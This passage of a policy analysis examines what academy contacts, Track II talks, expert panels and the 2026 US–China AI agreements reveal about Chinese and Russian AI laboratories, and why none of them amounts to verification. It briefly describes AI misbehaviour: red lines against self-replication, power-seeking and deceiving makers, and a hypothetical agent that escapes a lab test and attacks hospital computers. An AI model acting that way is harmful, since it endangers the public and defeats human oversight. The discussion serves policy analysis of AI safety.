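Someone at the launch could still have learned something from Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who said researchers needed a clearer understanding of how AI systems improve themselves. The remark may have been general, or it may have reflected something the laboratory had noticed in its own models. Unlike an analyst reading the summary, a colleague who knew Xu could ask which it was.

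Individual academicians also still speak in public. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported remarks by Jianqing Fan, a Princeton professor and member of the American academy, who said AI research must go together with work on problems such as keeping AI under effective human control. Speeches like this show that contact is still possible, but neither side learns much from them about the other's laboratories.

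### What more contact could yield

Regular contact with academicians would probably first produce names of researchers. Academicians know who trained whom, whose results colleagues trust, and which young researchers have just left for companies. Outsiders can work out much of this from published career histories, but a colleague can correct their mistakes and knows the people who publish little.

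Contact could also reveal research directions before papers appear, though with the same bias as the 2020 talks. A foreign academy would get a better picture by asking its Chinese partner to invite people from companies, or at least professors who advise those companies.

Contact could add the most on safety, because there is little public evidence of developers' internal practices. Without revealing secrets, a scientist who tests models may be willing to explain which tests are hard to run, which failures keep recurring and whether developers act on the results.

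Personal ties between scientists could also provide early warning, though nobody should count on it. A worried scientist is more likely to tell someone she has known for years than to write to a foreign embassy. After an accident, the same ties could help each side find out quickly whether the other had seen something similar. They have to exist before anyone needs them, and their value can't be measured in advance.

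Academicians don't know how many chips their country has, though they might know how many their own institute has. They also wouldn't normally see a company's unreleased models. Those who do military work would know about that work, but in China and Russia they could go to prison for describing it, and a foreign academy probably should not ask them to.

Silence from academicians would also mean very little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that observers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a covert project. If it does, an academic contact has a 5 per cent chance of hearing about it within a year and daring to mention it. If it doesn't, the contact has a 1 per cent chance of passing on a false rumour.

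after a year without a report: 95 ÷ (95 + 891) ≈ 9.6 per cent

after a report: 5 ÷ (5 + 9) ≈ 36 per cent

A year of reassuring conversations would hardly change the observers' minds. A specific warning would justify a serious search by other means.

### Who can still meet whom?

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the federation of European academies suspended the Russian academy's membership. That June, the White House told American government agencies to wind down their research with Russian state institutes. It left universities and other private bodies to decide for themselves, so the American academy could in principle still talk to Russians. But Ukrainian drones are hitting Russian data centres, so asking where Russia's computers are would sound like an attempt to identify targets.

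Relations with China are more open, but AI is a difficult subject. The 1979 US–China science agreement lapsed in August 2024. In December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. The agreement covers cooperation between governments, so it doesn't prevent academies from discussing AI, but it doesn't give them official backing to do so either. Britain's position is easier. British and Chinese ministers met in Beijing to discuss science in November 2025, according to the UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025), so the Royal Society may be a better first host than the American academy.

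American export rules also apply to conversations. The US Entity List names organisations that cannot receive certain American goods or technology without a licence, including the Chinese academy's Institute of Computing Technology, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai. Scientists can legally discuss published research with their staff. But an American who explained an unpublished chip technique to them could break the law, so a cautious university lawyer may advise against meeting them at all.

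Chinese travel rules are a bigger obstacle, because they keep the best-informed people at home. Beijing has long restricted travel by prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists. In 2026 it extended this to leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, who now need permission to go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose whom to restrict by how critical they are to the country, as well as by seniority and employer. The Business Times reported that by September, spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval even for short trips. Both reports are Bloomberg stories based on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the rules affect.

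Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September 2026. China may stop people who endanger "industrial or technological security" from leaving, and can bar anyone who engages in illegal activities abroad from travelling for six months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that only actual cases will show outsiders how broadly China applies the rules.

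The restrictions distort what foreigners hear. A Chinese AI researcher who attends a workshop in London is either someone the authorities consider unimportant or someone whose trip they have approved. If a regular guest stops coming, their work may have become sensitive, but they may also have changed jobs, fallen ill or lost their travel budget.

Foreigners can go to Beijing instead, as Ó hÉigeartaigh did, or meet online. A visit means the hosts don't have to apply to travel, but they must still follow the secrecy laws. These include the counter-espionage law and a revised state secrets law, which since May 2024 has also protected "work secrets", internal matters that fall short of state secrets. Visitors face risks too. Chinese authorities took Min Zin, an American political analyst, into custody in June 2026, according to The New Indian Express. The US government says China is holding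 him improperly, and the Chinese government says he is suspected of breaking Chinese law.

### The risk to colleagues

In 2022 and 2023 Russia arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Novosibirsk. Courts later sentenced Anatoly Maslov to 14 years for treason and Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director, to 15. Shiplyuk was reportedly accused of revealing secrets at a conference in China, and said the material was freely available online. Their colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had checked the scientists' papers and talks for restricted information beforehand. If that is true, the men were arrested even though they had followed the rules and spoken in a friendly country.

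Chinese scientists have reason to be careful in the United States as well. In January 2021 American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a Chinese-born professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding his links to China. They dropped the case a year later.

How governments describe these contacts matters a great deal. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), argues that Washington should see unofficial research talks "as intelligence, not concession". Li seems to mean only that Americans who attend them learn how Chinese thinking is changing, and should brief policymakers. That is sensible advice, but a Chinese prosecutor could quote the phrase against anyone who took part. On the Chinese side, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that security should not become a reason to treat all scientific exchange as a threat,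 according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Organisers can learn from colleagues honestly by telling everyone beforehand who will read the notes, asking only for what participants are free to say in public, letting them correct the summary, and refusing any list of questions from an official. Wolfgang Panofsky's Soviet and Chinese partners in the Cold War talks had clearance from their own governments. A professor who speaks without clearance today takes a far greater risk than they did, while the foreigner who repeats the conversation takes almost none.

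Leaving remarks unattributed protects participants but weakens the evidence. The Royal Society's note on the 2020 talks attributes nothing to anyone, so readers can't tell whether a remark came from the head of an institute or a junior lecturer. Secret reporting would probably damage the evidence more, because once scientists suspect that a friendly question comes from an intelligence agency, they will say only what their superiors have approved.

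### The case for trying anyway

The argument for more academy contact holds even if expectations are modest. A small workshop costs far less than one set of commercial satellite images of China, and it can address questions that no image can. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) points out that scientists are more comfortable than politicians with admitting uncertainty. Li adds that research contacts on AI grew while official relations were frozen, because private foundations pay for many of them and they need no agreement between governments.

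Chatham House also warns that scientific meetings are not free of politics, and that governments can use supposedly independent experts for their own ends. In China, experts are often already close to the state. In February 2025, researchers from the Chinese academy helped to launch a national AI safety network whose members include two bodies with direct government ties. Li acknowledges that Western partners can't always tell a Chinese colleague's own analysis from an official message. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find out what a laboratory is doing, but it matters much less for a channel meant to carry warnings, which have to reach officials anyway.

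A more damaging objection is that academies are the wrong partner. Universities know more about current methods, and companies have the models. The Chinese academy told Panofsky in the 1980s that it was not the right body for arms-control talks, and it would have good reason to say the same about frontier AI. An academy can still be useful as a host, even if it knows little about the subject. Ministries recognise its name, it will still exist in 20 years, and its invitation may help a company engineer get permission to attend. This is a reasonable hope, but no academy has yet tested it on frontier AI.

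Any such meeting would also have to be reciprocal. Cai thinks some exchanges could work, including reports of safety incidents, methods for testing models, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). She adds that China would not join a risk assessment system that the United States had designed alone. If the Royal Society asked how Z.ai tests a model before release, it should expect the same question about Google DeepMind. The Society could ask Hassabis, but it couldn't make him answer.

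The two academies could start with open-weight models, because testing them doesn't require anyone to disclose a secret. Scientists chosen by the academies could each download GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, run the same safety tests in their own countries and compare the results online, so nobody would need an exit permit. The British side would find out how competent its Chinese partners are, which tests they take seriously and whether they are free to publish an embarrassing result about a Chinese model, but it would learn nothing about the models that Z.ai has not released.

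## What have other dialogues and expert panels disclosed?

Chinese, Russian and Western experts already meet in several forums that no academy runs. These include Track I talks, which are between governments; Track II talks, which are unofficial and mostly involve scholars, scientists and former officials; and international panels that write reports on AI for governments. These forums may have other benefits, but they help with monitoring only if outsiders learned something from them that they could not have read elsewhere.

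### Seven years of talks on military AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security centre at Tsinghua University have held Track II talks on AI and national security since about 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written in spring 2024, reports that two foundations pay for the talks and the teams meet quietly in neutral countries. By then the teams had agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law, that people should oversee them, and that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

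The American position on the nuclear point was already public, because the Pentagon had adopted a similar rule in 2022, but Beijing had been less explicit. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in Lima in November 2024, so the Chinese participants had indicated early and accurately what their government would accept. This is probably the best result of any of the unofficial forums, but it concerns only a principle, and it is unclear whether the talks helped bring about the agreement.

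The two teams are also publishing a glossary. They discussed the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction", in Munich in February 2024. They compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published instead of writing shared ones, so anyone who reads both languages could have done the same.

The comparison is still useful because it shows that two negotiators could agree to ban autonomous weapons and mean different weapons. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. China gave a much narrower description in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks. Among other things, the weapon must be impossible to stop once it has started and able to learn to exceed what people expect of it. A drone that selects and attacks targets on its own but has an off switch would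 fit the Pentagon's definition but not China's.

Two of the American participants, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, discussed the talks in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman, a former official, said Track II is a safe place to try ideas because governments can deny any connection with them. Hass said some rounds seem to achieve nothing, and then several things move at once.

Edelman thought it important that people in Beijing now admit that the technology is moving faster than their government can keep up with. Chinese experts had also told him they worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Remarks like these help a government choose subjects on which China might cooperate. But they are second-hand and Edelman named nobody, so they are poor evidence about any particular laboratory or ministry.

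### Statements that scientists sign

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent scientists, mainly from China and the West. Meetings in Britain in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025 each ended with a public statement. Signatories have included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua.

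The Beijing statement proposed "red lines" for AI. It said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers. In Venice the scientists asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and fund research on verification. In Shanghai they asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them.

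In 2023 many people in the West doubted that senior Chinese researchers took the loss of control over AI seriously, and Chinese signatures on such statements were good evidence that some did. But a university professor's signature is evidence of that professor's attitude, and it reveals little about what happens inside DeepSeek.

The statements also give no way to tell whether a system has crossed a line. Tests have since shown Chinese and American models building working attacks on browser flaws and breaking into simulated company networks. The Beijing statement's line on cyberattacks concerns attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and a simulation causes neither. A developer could therefore sign the statement, release such a model, and argue that it had kept its word.

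### Panels that work from published research

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews what scientists know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. About a hundred experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries nominated advisers to comment on the drafts. China's adviser was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Russia had none. The report relies on publicly available research, so it is trustworthy as a survey but nearly useless as a source of new facts about a secretive programme.

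The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve as individuals. Its membership looks more promising for outsiders trying to learn about Chinese and Russian AI, because one of its two Chinese members, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud business, and its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, works at Sberbank. But the General Assembly asked the panel to assess existing research and limited it to non-military uses, and the panel can't demand documents from a company or a government.

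Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, so Beijing has a reason to favour this panel over smaller groups. A report that both China and the United States accepted would be useful even if it contained no new facts, but the United States voted against the panel's appointment, which makes joint acceptance less likely.

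In April 2025 more than a hundred researchers met in Singapore and drew up a list of priorities for safety research, the Singapore Consensus. Participants included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list covers how to assess risks, how to build systems that people can trust, and how to monitor and stop a system after its release. It also identifies research that competitors could share without helping each other build stronger models.

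A list of unsolved problems shows what experts from both countries think nobody can do yet, although an engineer who had a solution might have kept quiet about it.

The same few Chinese scientists appear in several of these forums. Zeng and Yao, for example, have signed statements of the International Dialogues and also advised on Bengio's report. A view heard in two forums may have come from the same person both times, so the forums are much less independent of each other than one might expect from their number.

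### Geneva, and the agreements of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. Both complaints were already familiar. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic", because neither side had done the preparatory work and they arrived with different ideas of the agenda. The Biden administration held no second round.

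Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again. In September, the two countries' trade negotiators met in New York and Washington and held what China's commerce ministry counts as the first session of the AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, also lead the AI dialogue. According to the ministry, the two sides exchanged views on AI's risks and benefits.

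The choice of leaders is probably the most informative part of that announcement. Beijing assigned the subject to its trade negotiators rather than its internet regulator, science ministry or armed forces. It may have done so only because the negotiators were already at the talks.

Each government then published a text at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely. In each, the government promises a communication channel for incidents and a further exchange, by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one. The American text uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI".

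Trump also said that Xi seemed to like the new name. China neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The matter is trivial, but it suggests that one leader's account of what the other thinks may not be reliable.

### What the incident channel might carry

Of the arrangements described here, only the channel is meant to carry unpublished information. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. In a speech in November, Bessent said the channel was still being set up. Sputnik, a Russian state agency, reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced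 models before release.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese laboratory and begins breaking into hospital computers abroad. A useful warning would describe what the agent can do, which software flaws it exploits and how a hospital could recognise it. American officials would learn more about an unreleased Chinese model from that warning than from all the dialogues so far. For that reason, Beijing might send it late or leave out the most helpful details, and Washington would be tempted to do the same if the agent were American.

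The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe the message. A state that had attacked the hospitals deliberately could report a runaway agent as an excuse, and the receiver couldn't tell from the message alone whether the report was true. If the model were open-weight, the receiver could at least test whether it was capable of such an attack.

A military incident might be handled through a channel other than the AI one. The Chinese and U.S. armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Xinhua lists this agreement separately from the AI channel. If an AI system on a warship opened fire by mistake, officials would first have to work out which channel to use.

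### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. American officials afterwards made larger claims about AI than the Chinese account supports (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

| Claim | Who made it | In Xinhua's account? |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control | Xi, at the meeting | Yes, as Xi's own proposal |
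| Humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes | Bessent, 20 November | No |
| Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved | Bessent, in the same interview | No |
| The two leaders will set up "joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, 20 November | No |
| Both leaders want AI regulation | Trump, in a report of 19 November | No |

No written statement from the talks includes the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The main evidence for it is what Bessent told the television channel CNBC. He was well placed to know, having travelled to Shenzhen with Trump, and Xi's remark about human control fits his account. But his descriptions of the agreement differ in scope, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He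 described it both as a rule on "any military decisions", which would cover a single drone choosing a single truck, and as a rule on major operations, which would not.

Differing definitions are a problem here too. Bessent said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". If Xi agreed to that sentence using the Chinese definition of "autonomous", he may have conceded very little.

After Lima, by contrast, both governments included the principle on nuclear weapons in their written accounts, so nobody had to rely on an interview to know that Xi had accepted it. The Shenzhen claim may be just as true, but outsiders should treat it as an American official's report of a conversation until Beijing confirms it.

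Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. The claim that both leaders want regulation reached the public through Fox News, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On the same trip, Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, so a Chinese analyst would struggle to work out American policy from his remarks.

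Vladimir Putin joined the two leaders for a three-way meeting, but they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks. Nothing public suggests that Russia has a comparable government channel on AI with Washington.

The second session of the AI dialogue was due by the end of November, but neither government seems to have announced that it took place. Relations had cooled by then. The United States had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips on 16 November, and on 30 November it warned American firms about growing risks in China, including possible travel restrictions on their staff. Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

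### Does talking give Washington a view of Chinese AI?

Some former American officials think dialogue with China yields useful information. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She thinks a country that refuses to talk cannot understand where the other side is vulnerable, "much less how to exploit it".

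She has a point about policy. Someone who meets the same Chinese officials every few months can notice which subjects they have stopped avoiding and which questions they now ask. A published statement leaves out most of this because a ministry has removed anything that might offend. Her argument is weaker for the laboratories, because trade negotiators don't know how DeepSeek trains its models and would have no reason to explain it if they did.

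Chu's last phrase also shows why China would be careful. If Americans say publicly that they attend talks to find weaknesses they can exploit, it makes sense for Beijing to send people who know little.

Both sides risk revealing sensitive information, for example when they discuss pre-release testing. An American who explains how to test whether a model could help with biological weapons reveals which steps American scientists consider hard. One who explains why a test was necessary may reveal that an unreleased model did surprisingly well on it. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model to pass the test. Officials can reduce these risks by sharing methods while keeping questions and results private, but then each side learns less about the other's models.

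Bessent's double role makes candour even harder. His department leads the dialogue and also wrote November's chip restrictions with the National Security Council. If a Chinese official told him that a laboratory depended on rented chips in Malaysia, the next set of rules might target that arrangement.

In the same weeks, others got more information from companies than the dialogue is known to have got from governments. *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (News, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen model on its own chips. Jensen Huang, who had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he now believed computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. Wu spoke when investors wanted to know how Chinese developers would cope without American chips, and Huang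 was answering an investigation. Nobody in the AI dialogue has comparable power over the other side's participants.

### The Chinese case for American disclosure

Chinese experts often think that less is known about closed American models than about Chinese ones, and that American companies should disclose first.

This has considerable merit, because Chinese researchers cannot download Claude or GPT and test them as Americans test GLM-5.3. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the model's skill at cyberattacks alarmed officials in China and the United States, but Chinese scientists had to rely on what Anthropic and a few Western testers chose to publish. If the most capable systems are also the most dangerous, then the biggest gap in the world's knowledge of AI concerns systems built in California.

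The argument is stronger for what models can do than for how developers handle them. American companies usually publish long safety reports with their main models, but CAISI had to measure GLM-5.2's safeguards itself.

Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained on sensitive data and are capable of hacking, according to A News. If the controls covered published weights, foreigners would lose access to the Chinese models that worry them most, which could soon weaken Beijing's side of the case.

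Which side discloses first may matter less than the demand suggests, because each side lacks different information. Chinese experts want to know what unreleased American models can do, and Americans want to know how Chinese companies test and guard their models. OpenAI could describe the results of its dangerous-capability tests on a new model, and Moonshot could describe who had the authority to stop a release, without either giving the other a model or a training method. Both governments would still have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

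### Why none of this verifies anything

Verification requires a precise promise, a way of measuring compliance, and access. The scientists' statements don't meet the first requirement, because the developers have promised nothing. The panels have no right of access. The September agreements commit the two governments to hold a meeting and open a line of communication. Checking whether they had done so would be easy but would reveal nothing about anyone's AI.

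The military agreement would be hard to verify even if it were in writing. Suppose a system proposes 100 targets an hour and one officer has to approve each of them. The officer has 36 seconds per target and may approve them all. This would meet the requirement in Bessent's wording that a human be involved, but someone observing the strikes couldn't tell whether an officer had approved them or the software had acted alone. Inspectors inside the command post could confirm that the approval button exists, but a software update could remove it after they left.

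Bessent's proposed exchange on testing comes closest to something that could become verification. But Chinese testers would need an American company's permission to check its claims about a closed model, and neither government's September text provides for such permission.
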